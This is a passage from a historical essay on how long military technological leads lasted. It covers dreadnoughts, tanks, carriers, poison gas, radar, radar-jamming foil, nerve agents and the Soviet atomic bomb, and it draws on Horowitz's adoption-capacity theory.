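Germany gave up trying to keep pace with Britain in about 1912. A crisis with France and Britain over Morocco in 1911 had alarmed the government about the state of its army, and the number of new battleships dropped from four a year to two. A navy law of 1912 provided 15,000 more officers and men, because a fleet of short-service conscripts was fully ready for only about four months a year. The navy then couldn't find enough engineers and petty officers. In 1913 the chancellor and the treasury blocked Tirpitz's next expansion. Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the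 chancellor, wrote in 1914 that the English "always will be able to build twice what we can".

Bönker thinks the race "was decided almost as soon as it started". Seligmann adds that Britain would probably have won even without the new design, since it had outbuilt France and Russia combined in ordinary battleships for two decades. This seems right. Britain's monopoly on the design lasted just under three years, and it stayed ahead until the war because of its shipyards and taxes.

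### What the battleships decided

Britain never used its monopoly on dreadnoughts. In early 1909 it had several in service and Germany had none, and German officers feared a surprise attack on their fleet in harbor. A junior British minister had boasted that the Royal Navy would strike before the other side could read in the newspapers that war had begun. But the British government did not want a preventive war, and its superiority in older ships already made the country fairly safe.

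When war came in 1914, the Royal Navy closed the exits from the North Sea and cut off most of Germany's overseas trade. The battle fleet stayed mainly in Scottish waters, where it protected the cruisers that stopped merchant ships. Germany grew short of food, fertilizer and raw materials, and by the winter of 1916–17 many people in its cities were hungry. Historians disagree about how much of the hunger came from the blockade and how much from German mismanagement and the drafting of farm workers. The blockade helped to defeat Germany, but it took four years and needed the Allied armies as well. It also depended on Britain's position across Germany's routes to the Atlantic.

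The battle both navies had prepared for settled much less. At Jutland, on 31 May and 1 June 1916, Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 21. Britain lost 14 ships, three of them battlecruisers, and about 6,100 men. Germany lost 11 ships and about 2,550 men. The German fleet escaped, but Britain's blockade of Germany continued.

The result would have surprised Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy before the war. In June 1914 he calculated that the ships in Britain's last three programs could fire nearly four times the weight of shells that their German equivalents could. Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, who later commanded the fleet at Jutland, told him it was "highly dangerous" to assume that British ships were better fighting machines. At Jutland three British battlecruisers blew up. Historians have usually blamed thin armor, but Skold finds another explanation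 plausible, that crews had stored ammunition unsafely so they could fire faster. If so, safer storage might have saved the ships.

Superiority in battleships was also little help against submarines. In 1909 Rear Admiral Sir Edmond Slade told the government that he was less worried about the German battle fleet than about attacks on trade, which he expected to come from armed merchant ships. In April 1917 submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of Allied and neutral shipping, a rate that threatened Britain with defeat until convoys and other countermeasures reduced it. Britain's lead in battleships helped decide the war but did not settle the rivalry, because Germany was building battleships again in the 1930s.

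### Tanks, 1916 to 1918

Britain used tanks in battle 18 months before Germany did, a longer lead than the United States would have over the Soviet Union in deployed ICBMs. It first used them on 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. Of the 49 tanks available, about a third broke down or got stuck before they reached the starting line. The rest moved at roughly walking pace and helped the infantry capture the village of Flers. France developed tanks independently and first used them in April 1917. Germany did not send its own into action until March 1918 and built only about twenty. It had little steel to spare, and the early British machines had not impressed its generals.

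At Cambrai, on 20 November 1917, the British attacked with 476 tanks, 378 of them for fighting and the rest for supply and other support work. They advanced up to five miles in a day, when armies often gained only hundreds of yards. The artillery contributed by opening fire without the usual ranging shots, which kept the attack a surprise. By nightfall 179 tanks were out of action, nearly two-thirds of them because they had broken down or got stuck. Ten days later the Germans counterattacked without any tanks of their own and recovered most of the ground.

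The tanks of 1918 were better, but they still wore out within days. More than 400 fought at Amiens on 8 August, and only six were fit for action four days later. They could help an army break into the enemy's line, but they couldn't carry the advance much further. Germany also used field guns, wider trenches and other methods against them. Tanks helped the Allies win several battles, but few historians think the monopoly decided the war.

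### Tanks in 1940

After 1918 Britain had the most experience with tanks and some of the most original thinkers about them. In 1927 its army assembled an Experimental Mechanized Force, a small all-motorized formation with tanks, artillery and infantry, but disbanded it within two years. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to have tanks, but German officers studied the British exercises, tested tanks secretly in the Soviet Union, and formed their first three armored divisions in 1935. Each division combined tanks with motorized infantry, artillery and engineers, and used radio to coordinate them.

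In May 1940 Germany attacked in the west with fewer tanks than its opponents. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser gives these numbers:

| | Tanks |
|---|---|
| Germany | 2,439 |
| France | 3,254 |
| Britain | 640 |
| Belgium and the Netherlands | 310 |

The British figure includes a division that had not yet arrived. About 60 percent of the German tanks were light models, armed only with machine guns or a 20-millimeter cannon. The best French tanks had thicker armor and more powerful guns, but in most French tanks the commander also had to load and fire the gun himself, and many had no radio.

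Germany put all its tanks into ten armored divisions and sent seven through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French expected to slow any large force. France had armored divisions too, but it spread a large part of its tanks among battalions that supported the infantry. German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May with heavy air support, and tanks reached the English Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

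Historians explain the collapse in different ways. Robert Doughty emphasizes the French doctrine of "methodical battle", in which senior commanders controlled each step of an attack or defense. This made sense after 1918 but was too slow once German tanks had broken through. Ernest May, in *Strange Victory*, puts more weight on intelligence. The Allies sent their best mobile forces into Belgium because they misjudged where the main attack would come. Frieser argues that Germany had no master plan for lightning war, and that its gamble worked partly because commanders such as Heinz Guderian ignored orders to slow down.

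These explanations overlap, but if Doughty is right, France would have had trouble wherever the Germans attacked, whereas if May is right, France might have held out with the same tanks and doctrine by keeping a strong reserve behind Sedan. None of the three thinks Germany won because it had invented a better tank.

The German advantage decided the campaign in France but not the war. The Soviet Union survived enormous losses in 1941, learned to use large armored formations, and in 1942 built about four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns as Germany.

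### Aircraft carriers

Britain's early lead was clearest in carriers. In August 1917 a British pilot made the first landing on a moving warship, HMS *Furious*. In July 1918 seven aircraft from the ship bombed a German airship base and destroyed two airships. HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, entered service that September. The United States commissioned its first carrier, the converted coal ship *Langley*, in March 1922, and Japan completed the *Hosho* that December. The United States was 42 months behind Britain, and Japan was 51 months behind. Britain itself shortened Japan's lag by allowing about thirty British instructors to go there in 1921 to train naval airmen.

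In September 1939 Britain still had the most carriers, with seven to Japan's six and America's five. But it had only about 230 naval aircraft, while one large American carrier could operate about 80. American carriers could operate so many partly because of practice on the *Langley*. Captain Joseph Reeves had his crew park aircraft on the flight deck instead of storing them below after each landing, and drilled the crew in launching and landing quickly. The ship went from carrying about a dozen aircraft to about forty.

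Britain had also made an organizational mistake, or at least an unlucky choice, when it merged its naval and army air services into the Royal Air Force in April 1918. The new service gave priority to bombers. The navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939, and meanwhile it had few senior officers who knew much about flying. The US Navy kept its own aircraft, gave them a separate bureau in 1921, and after 1926 had to choose carrier captains from officers trained in aviation.

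By the end of 1941, Japan had launched a much larger carrier attack than Britain had. In November 1940, 21 old-fashioned British biplanes from one carrier put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. A year later, Japan sent about 350 aircraft from six carriers against Pearl Harbor. Japan's advantage was also short-lived. It lost four of the six carriers at Midway in June 1942, and the United States commissioned 17 large *Essex*-class carriers before the war ended. Japan could not match that construction or replace its experienced pilots quickly enough.

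### Adoption-capacity theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory*, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that a country's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on whether it can afford the innovation and whether its armed forces can reorganize to use it. Horowitz defines the cost side, *financial intensity*, as "the particular resource mobilization requirements" of adopting a major innovation (quoted in Brow 2017, *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*). *Organizational capital* is an organization's ability to change its recruiting, training and operations. Horowitz judges it by signs such as how much a force experiments, how narrowly it defines its main task, and how old it is, since old organizations tend to have more people with reasons to resist change.

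Together the two requirements give four rough predictions:

| Money needed | Reorganization needed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Little | The innovation spreads quickly and the first user gains little |
| Much | Little | Rich countries gain most |
| Little | Much | Flexible newcomers gain at the expense of established powers |
| Much | Much | Few countries adopt it, and those that do keep their lead longer |

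A country that cannot adopt an innovation may look for allies or a countermeasure. According to Princeton University Press's summary, Horowitz's cases include all-big-gun battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. The book has no chapter on tanks, so they are a useful outside test of its argument.

Battleships fit the theory well. They required a lot of money but only moderate reorganization, and the richest naval power stayed ahead. Countries without suitable shipyards could buy them, as Brazil did when it ordered three from Britain in 1906. Brazil soon ran into financial trouble, its sailors mutinied over their conditions, and it sold the third ship to the Ottoman Empire before it was finished. Britain seized the ship in 1914 and added it to its own fleet.

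Tanks also fit the theory, at least in 1940. France could afford as many as Germany, but Germany had reorganized more of its army around them. The theory is less helpful in explaining the result of the campaign, since an army can adopt tanks well and still attack in the wrong place. Carriers needed both money and reorganization, and few countries built a large carrier force. But the theory's prediction of a longer lead holds only if Britain is left out, because Britain started early and had the money but still fell behind.

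Horowitz could reply that Britain lacked the organizational capital, but that is easy to conclude after the fact. An observer in 1918 would have seen Britain experimenting more with carriers than any other country, and in 1927 the same was true of tanks. Judged by experimentation, Britain should have stayed ahead in both. An organization's age isn't much help as a measure either, because the German army had a long tradition, although defeat and the treaty had forced it to rebuild. Unless researchers can measure organizational capital before the outcome is known, they risk attributing it to whichever side did better.

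Britain may also seem to have fallen behind because it was preparing for a different war. The Royal Navy expected to fight in European waters, within reach of land-based bombers, and from the late 1930s it built carriers that had armored flight decks but held fewer aircraft. Large air groups were more useful in the Pacific, where land bases were far apart. Brow keeps Horowitz's emphasis on money and organization but adds political rivalry and secrecy. Secrecy is hard to ignore because Britain was training the airmen of a future enemy.

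## Poison gas, radar and nerve agents: wartime leads and the enemy's answer

Horowitz's theory is mainly about which countries manage to copy a new weapon, but during a war copying is often too slow to matter. Troops under attack need protection within days or weeks, and they can often get it long before their own factories can make the same weapon. The leader's advantage then ends when the enemy has a working countermeasure, even if the enemy needs much longer to copy the weapon. To field a countermeasure, the enemy has to identify what is hitting it, devise an answer and get that answer to the front. In the two world wars, identification took anywhere from minutes to several months.

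### Chlorine at Ypres

France and Germany had both used irritant gases before April 1915, with little effect. In January Germany fired about 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians near Bolimów, in Poland, but the weather was too cold for the gas to work. Chlorine was much more dangerous because it damages the lungs and can kill. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing it from cylinders and letting the wind carry it, because Germany had plenty of chlorine but was short of shells.

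*The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (Humphries and Maker, 2007) contains a translation of the German official history's account of the attack. German troops had installed more than 5,700 cylinders along about six kilometers of front north of the Belgian town of Ypres. They planned to open them at dawn on 22 April, but unfavorable wind delayed them until six in the evening. The cloud drifted into two French divisions at about two meters per second, and many of the defenders fled. One German division reached its objective, the high ground near Pilkem, 25 minutes after leaving its trenches. By nightfall the Allies no longer had a continuous line north of Ypres, and the Germans had captured 1,800 French soldiers and 51 guns.

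The Germans had almost no fresh troops to send through the gap. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, was moving forces to the Eastern Front, and wanted the attack mainly to test the gas and hide the transfer. The local army's chief of staff recalled in 1931 that the army had asked for an extra division and Falkenhayn had refused. Falkenhayn had few divisions to spare, doubted that the gas would work, and did not want to keep a division idle for weeks waiting for the right wind. No written record of the request survives, but the refusal fits his instruction that the army "should not aim for too distant an objective". The division at Pilkem also had to stop because its neighbors had fallen behind, as the gas had worked less well in front of them.

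According to the official history, approaching darkness was a main reason for the failure. A dawn attack would have helped, but the Germans would still have been short of reserves.

The Allies had some warning. The Belgian general staff had told the French that a gas attack was possible, and the British had known of the preparations for several days but assumed the attempt would fail. The surprise therefore came more from disbelief than from German secrecy.

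Chlorine was easy to identify by its strong smell and visible color, and chemists knew how to neutralize it. When the Germans released more on 24 April, Canadian troops with improvised protection gave up only a little ground. In another attack on 2 May, ten days after the first, the gas had a "negligible" effect on troops with simple protection, according to the official history, although gusty winds and broken telephone lines had also spoiled that attack. The British army issued chemically treated cotton pads in May and 2.5 million treated flannel hoods in June.

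Copying the weapon took longer. Zoghlami (2021), in *Franco-British responses to chemical warfare, 1915–8*, says France and Britain were almost wholly unprepared for gas warfare but replied in kind within six months. Britain first released chlorine at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915. The gas helped two divisions advance, but elsewhere it hung around the British trenches. In the first three days, the British army suffered more than 2,600 casualties from its own gas, seven of them fatal.

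Germany had also chosen a weapon that suited its enemies better. The prevailing wind on the Western Front blows from the west, toward what were then the German lines. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, one of the German commanders, had worried about this beforehand. Britain made 150 of the 220 gas-cloud attacks between April 1915 and the end of the war, and Germany made 50.

### Mustard gas

The Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Gas Warfare in World War I* describes how troops panicked after each new gas, then regained their confidence once they had better training and protection. Sometimes the protection came first. The British expected Germany to use phosgene, a more lethal lung poison, and had treated their hoods against it before the first German phosgene attack on them in December 1915.

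Much the same happened with the German "Blue Cross" shells of July 1917. These held an arsenic compound meant to pass through mask filters as fine dust and make men sneeze until they tore off their masks, exposing them to a deadlier gas. The British had already thought of the same trick and had given their troops around Ypres an extra filter between April and June (Jones 1991, *1915*). The German shells also rarely made the dust fine enough. By then the standard British mask had a separate filter box, which chemists could modify against new gases, as Jones notes in *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas*. All British troops had this mask by January 1917.

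Masks gave only partial protection against mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and inflames the eyes some hours after contact and can stay dangerous on the ground for days. Germany first used it near Ypres on the night of 12–13 July 1917, firing about 50,000 shells. The British soldiers felt little at first, so many did not keep their masks on. Chemists identified the substance within three days, but this did little to protect the troops. Special clothing was seldom available when they needed it, and there was never enough chloride of lime, a bleaching powder, to clean large areas of ground. In the first three weeks the British had more than 14,000 mustard casualties, about 500 of whom died. Most of the others needed weeks of treatment.

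Britain and France could have had mustard gas first, but both rejected it in 1916 because it did not seem poisonous enough. They later had to learn the dangerous work of making it. According to Jones, the French managed it only by accepting factory casualties comparable to those at the front. A British factory near Bristol filled nearly 60,000 gas shells in October 1918, but Bristol Museums says most came too late for use in the war.

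| German weapon | First use against the Allies in the west | Useful protection | Allied copy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine cloud | 22 April 1915 | 2 to 10 days (improvised), about 2 months (hoods) | 5 months (Britain) |
| Phosgene cloud | 19 December 1915, against the British | Already issued | 2 months (French shells) |
| Mustard gas | 12 July 1917 | Only partial by the end of the war | 11 months (France), 14 months (Britain) |

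Germany had a monopoly on mustard gas for eleven months, with no full countermeasure against it, and still lost the war. The main reason is that mustard gas is better for keeping soldiers off ground than for helping them capture it, because German troops could not safely cross areas they had just poisoned. In 1917 they used it mostly to disrupt Allied attacks, and in 1918 to silence artillery and block the flanks of their own offensives. German writers later claimed that it had delayed the British offensive at Ypres by two weeks, but Jones finds no evidence for this.

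The Allied copy of mustard gas also threatened Germany more than the German gas had threatened the Allies, because Germany lacked the materials to replace contaminated uniforms. A colleague of Haber's said Haber had warned General Erich Ludendorff not to use mustard gas unless Germany was sure to win within a year. Jones thinks the story may be apocryphal, but its forecast was about right.

Historians still disagree about how useful gas was. L. F. Haber, a historian of gas warfare and Fritz Haber's son, called it a failure. Others point out that every major army kept using more of it, and that soldiers fought worse even in good masks. The dispute is about harassment and local successes, and few would argue that gas decided the war.

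### The magnetron and the U-boats

Radar finds objects by sending pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. Britain, Germany and several other countries developed it independently in the 1930s, so no side had a monopoly on it when war began in 1939. The important lead came later, in radar that used very short wavelengths.

The width of a radar beam depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A British aircraft radar of 1943 with a wavelength of 9 centimeters and a dish 71 centimeters across had a beam about ten degrees wide. The older British set, with a wavelength of 1.7 meters, would have needed a dish about 13 meters across, wider than a Spitfire's wingspan, to produce an equally narrow beam. The difficulty was making short waves powerful enough to return detectable echoes.

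In February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot built a *cavity magnetron* at the University of Birmingham. A magnetic field in the device makes electrons swirl past hollows in a copper block, which produces radio waves much as blowing across the top of a bottle produces a note. Their first model produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of just under 10 centimeters, and industrial versions soon produced many kilowatts.

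Hans Hollmann had patented a similar magnetron in Germany in the 1930s, and Soviet engineers had built one. German radar engineers preferred other tubes with a steadier frequency, and they had largely given up on centimeter waves before the British sets appeared. The British led because they saw how the magnetron could be used and developed it quickly.

Britain did not have the factories to exploit the magnetron alone. In September 1940, a mission under the scientist Henry Tizard took one to the United States, along with other secrets, to seek industrial help. American companies began to manufacture magnetrons, and a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed radars around them. Sharing this technology helped Britain, which had the lead, because the United States was a future ally with far more factories.

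The new radar was especially useful against German submarines (U-boats), which had to surface regularly to recharge their batteries, usually at night. From 1941 British escort ships carried a centimetric set (one with a wavelength of several centimeters) that could detect a surfaced U-boat at about three miles. Aircraft at first had only the older radar. In June 1942 British aircraft began to combine it with a powerful searchlight to attack U-boats at night in the Bay of Biscay, which many of them had to cross. By that autumn, only a few months later, many U-boats had a receiver called Metox that detected the older radar in time for them to dive.

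In March 1943 British aircraft began anti-submarine patrols with centimetric radar. Metox could not detect it, and U-boat crews reported attacks without any warning.

German engineers already had the magnetron from a similar radar, which they had recovered from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam at the beginning of February. But the navy was slow to conclude that aircraft were hunting U-boats with the same technology. Its experts considered infrared detectors, among other explanations, and in the summer they came to suspect that Metox itself was giving off radio waves that the aircraft could follow. A captured British airman seems to have encouraged this theory. Metox did give off weak signals, and the navy ordered its crews to switch the receivers off. Naxos, a receiver for centimeter waves, appeared in September 1943, about six months after the first patrols, and early versions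 worked poorly.

The campaign turned during those six months. The figures below are for the whole world, and published counts of U-boat losses differ slightly.

| 1943 | Merchant shipping sunk by submarines (tons) | U-boats lost |
|---|---|---|
| January | 203,000 | 6 |
| February | 359,000 | 19 |
| March | 627,000 | 15 |
| April | 328,000 | 15 |
| May | 265,000 | 41 |
| June | 96,000 | 17 |
| July | 252,000 | 37 |
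| August | 87,000 | 25 |

On 24 May Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the German navy, withdrew his U-boats from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. They returned in the autumn but never again came close to cutting those routes.

It is hard to give radar most of the credit, because several other things changed at about the same time. The number of very-long-range Liberator bombers, which could protect convoys in the middle of the Atlantic, rose from about twenty at the end of March to about forty in mid-April. Small aircraft carriers began to sail with convoys. The Allies also had enough escorts to form support groups, which could hunt a U-boat for hours without leaving a convoy unprotected. Ships located U-boats from their radio messages, and codebreakers read many of those messages and used them to steer convoys away.

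The timing helps somewhat to separate these causes. Many escorts already had centimetric radar in 1942, when U-boats sank more than six million tons of shipping, so radar alone could not have been enough. Codebreaking can't explain the whole change either. British codebreakers had recovered the main Atlantic U-boat cipher in December 1942 and lost it for only about ten days in March, while Germany was reading an important Allied convoy code until June. The main change in May was that ships and aircraft sank many more U-boats, which points to the extra escorts and aircraft and to the radar that helped them find their targets. In early May, escorts defending convoy ONS 5 used radar in thick fog to find U-boats whose crews could not see them, and sank several.

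Radar also contributed to U-boat losses indirectly. Because Metox no longer protected boats at night, Dönitz ordered them to cross the Bay of Biscay submerged in darkness and to surface by day, when they could at least see aircraft coming. Aircraft crews then spotted some of these boats by eye and sank them, which makes it almost impossible to count how many losses radar caused.

The Allies probably needed centimetric radar to win the Battle of the Atlantic as suddenly as they did in May 1943, but American shipyards were building merchant ships so quickly that Germany would have struggled to win anyway. Without the radar, the Allies would have lost more ships and men, and might have had to postpone the invasion of France.

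### Foil that both sides kept secret

A much simpler device, strips of metal foil, could confuse radar. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects its waves strongly, so a bundle dropped from an aircraft produces a cloud of false echoes. The main German gun-laying radar had a wavelength of about 53 centimeters, so strips of about 27 centimeters would jam it. The British called their foil "Window", and the Germans called theirs "Düppel".

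Britain had Window, strips of foil that jammed radar, ready in the spring of 1942 but did not use it for more than a year. The foil would also have jammed the radar that British night fighters relied on, and some officials feared that Germany would copy the strips and bomb British cities again. Germany had itself tested foil by 1942. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, reportedly restricted further work because he feared that the British would learn of the method, which they already knew.

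The fear of copying was reasonable, since anyone could pick up a foil strip from a field and see how it worked. The better question was which side would lose more if both used foil. By 1943 Britain was sending hundreds of bombers over Germany at a time, while most German bombers were committed elsewhere. Britain also expected to get night-fighter radars that coped better with foil.

The Royal Air Force finally used Window on 24 July 1943, against Hamburg. It lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 48. Later raids that week caused a firestorm and killed tens of thousands of people.

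German defenders understood the trick almost at once but couldn't replace all their radars. They sent fighters to look for bombers by the light of fires and searchlights, or used a running radio commentary to guide the fighters into the bomber stream. Over the following months they introduced an airborne radar with a much longer wavelength, which the existing strips did not jam. In March 1944 Britain lost 95 of 795 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg.

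Window therefore brought Britain a few months of lower losses. In hindsight, Britain waited too long to use it, because the secrecy protected little and a growing bomber force was flying without the foil. But the government did not know about the German tests, and the bombing of 1940–41 had made it cautious.

### Tabun and sarin

Germany's lead in nerve agents was longer and apparently complete. These chemicals block an enzyme that lets muscles relax after a nerve signal, so victims go into convulsions and can suffocate within minutes. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader synthesized the first, tabun, in 1936 while looking for a pesticide, according to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*. He and his colleagues found sarin, which is more poisonous, about two years later.

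A factory at Dyhernfurth, near what is now Wrocław in Poland, began to produce tabun in 1942, using concentration camp prisoners for some of the most dangerous work. By the end of the war it had made about 12,000 tons. Germany produced only small quantities of sarin. The British and Americans learned what tabun was only in the spring of 1945, after capturing German shells. For about three years Germany alone produced a weapon that its western enemies did not know existed, but it never used tabun in battle.

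The best-known explanation for why Germany did not use its nerve agents is that its leaders thought the Allies had them too. *Poison Gas in World War II*, an online history that cites the chemical weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker, says that German intelligence believed the United States and the Soviet Union had developed similar weapons. History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* reports the chemist Frank Dinan's argument that Otto Ambros, an industrial chemist who helped run the German program, exaggerated to Hitler the Allies' ability to retaliate with chemical weapons.

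The evidence for this conversation is thin. It comes largely from Ambros, who described it while on trial at Nuremberg, where the court convicted him over the use of slave labor at Auschwitz. He said he told Hitler in May 1943 that the Allies could make more mustard gas than Germany, and that they probably knew about tabun because chemists had published work on related compounds for decades. He had an interest in appearing to have restrained Hitler. But his guess about tabun was sensible, since British chemists were studying a weaker relative of the nerve agents during the war, though they had not found tabun or sarin.

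Hitler's mistaken belief that the Allies also had tabun may not have mattered much. In May 1942 Winston Churchill had publicly promised to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and the Allies had large stocks of older gases. By 1943 they also had far more bombers within reach of enemy cities than Germany did. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that sensible army officers had opposed gas for this reason. Speer was also defending himself, but his explanation does not depend on Hitler's mistake about tabun. Only Germany had nerve agents, but mustard gas would have been enough for the Allies to retaliate.

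*The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* also emphasizes retaliation, and finds little evidence for the popular story that Hitler held back because he had been gassed in 1918. It also suggests that gas would have contaminated ground that fast-moving German troops needed to cross. This explains 1940 better than later years, because Dyhernfurth started production only after the quickest German victories, and a retreating army has less reason to worry about the ground it leaves behind.

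Germany's best chance to use tabun was probably in June 1944. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops in the Normandy landings, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach might have cost them their foothold. Tabun might therefore have decided a battle and perhaps delayed the liberation of France. But it could hardly have stopped the Soviet army or the Allied bombers, and German civilians would have faced retaliatory gas attacks without enough protection.

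### Why surprise is hard to combine with mass

A new weapon is most effective when it is used by surprise and in large numbers, with troops ready to exploit it, against an enemy that is slow to understand it. Commanders find these conditions hard to combine because they don't want to stake an offensive on something they have never tried. Falkenhayn would not commit a division to exploit an attack with untested gas, and the test gave away the surprise. Britain likewise gave away the surprise of the tank by using its few dozen on the Somme in 1916.

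Building up a large stock before using a new weapon does not ensure that it will be decisive. Germany did this with mustard gas and fired more than a million shells in about ten days, but it had no plan that could turn Allied casualties into victory. Waiting also gives the enemy time to have the same idea, as happened with the foil used against radar, or to gain command of the air, as the Allies did while Germany was filling its tabun shells.

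Centimetric radar avoided most of these problems because it improved something the Allies were already doing. Crews could exploit it on every patrol, without needing a single great attack. Each success gave the Germans only an ambiguous clue, since the crew of a lost U-boat could not report how an aircraft had found them. A gas attack, by contrast, was obvious to everyone who survived it. The atomic bomb that the United States used in August 1945 was at least as conspicuous, but Japan could not improvise a countermeasure in ten days.

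## How the Soviet Union caught up with the atomic bomb

Nobody had a defense against the atomic bomb comparable to the gas mask against poison gas, so the American monopoly lasted until another country built its own bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the first American test. The United States had been racing Germany, which it feared, rather than the Soviet Union, its wartime ally.

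### The race against Germany

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and published the result almost immediately. By the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Physicists who had fled from Hitler, such as Leo Szilard in the United States and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, feared a Nazi bomb and urged their new governments to act. The United States was slow to commit. It spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the three years from September 1942 as in the three years before, as calculated in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

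American scientists were most afraid of a German bomb in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that German scientists knew as much as American ones. The warning also served his aim of speeding up the American program.

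Hitler decided against a full effort in the same month. The Germans also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. German physicists continued with a small reactor project but made two serious mistakes. They measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. This left them dependent on heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also arranged their uranium in layers for most of the war, although a lattice of separate lumps works better. They first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came close to a self-sustaining reaction, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

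The physicist Werner Heisenberg did not yet have a working reactor or any plutonium when the Americans captured him, so Steury (2005) is wrong to say in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that he was on the verge of building a bomb.

The Allies learned only gradually how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb. British intelligence had a spy in German scientific publishing and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and by the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not rely on this conclusion, because failing to find a German bomb program did not prove there was none. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies, reached the same conclusion from captured documents and laboratories. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the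 spring of 1945. By then the American bomb was nearly ready, and the target was Japan. Once the German threat had gone, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb.

### Where the 49 months came from

Soviet physicists followed the early work on fission closely. In 1940 they noticed that prominent scientists had stopped appearing in American journals, and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. After Germany invaded in 1941, nuclear research became a much lower priority for the Soviet Union. When the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory in Moscow in 1943, the project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

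The bombing of Hiroshima prompted a Soviet crash program to build an atomic bomb. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, dates the program from 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, when Stalin set up a special committee on the bomb under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale program | September 1942 | August 1945 | 35 |
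| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 49 |
| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | 45 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 |

The later start accounted for 35 months, most of the final lag. The Soviet Union lost another 14 months before its first reactor worked, and after that it roughly matched the American wartime schedule. The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviet Union, because American physicists had already done much of the work on their reactor before September 1942.

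The main obstacle was a shortage of uranium. A graphite reactor needs about 50 metric tons of it, and in 1943 the Soviet Union had only a couple of tons. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. The Soviet Union opened mines in Central Asia, using forced labor, and took ore from the countries its army had occupied.

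| Uranium mined for the Soviet program (metric tons) | In the Soviet Union | In East Germany and Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 15 | 0 |
| 1946 | 50 | 60 |
| 1947 | 129 | 209 |
| 1948 | 182 | 452 |
| 1949 | 279 | 989 |

By the end of 1947 the Soviet Union's uranium total was about 460 tons, close to the 500 that the American wartime plutonium program had used. A large reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, started up in June 1948. In such a reactor, some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which workers then have to separate chemically from the intensely radioactive fuel.

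The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949, 20 months later than the target the government had set in 1946. If the program had met that target, it would have been only 29 months behind the United States. The country had enough plutonium for only one bomb, and the test used it. According to Holloway, there was not enough for a second bomb until 1 November, or for a third until 28 December.

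Producing plutonium delayed the Soviet bomb more than designing it did. Soviet designers had already worked out a better bomb than the one they tested, but Beria insisted on the American design because it was known to work. Most American spending had also gone into fissile material, with about 80 percent going to the uranium and plutonium plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and 4 percent to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed.

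### Spies, a published report and captured uranium

Soviet spies supplied about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate. Ord lists these among the most important sources:

| Spy | Position | Information |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the British report on a uranium bomb, September 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British project, at Los Alamos from August 1944 | British research, then a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb in 1945 |
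| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Description of the plutonium bomb and ways to purify plutonium, October 1944 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | The explosive lenses and the initiator, September 1945 |

The lenses are shaped charges that focus an explosion inward to squeeze the plutonium, and the initiator supplies the first neutrons. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) adds Oscar Seborer, a Los Alamos engineer whose role the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes first described that year. Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015).

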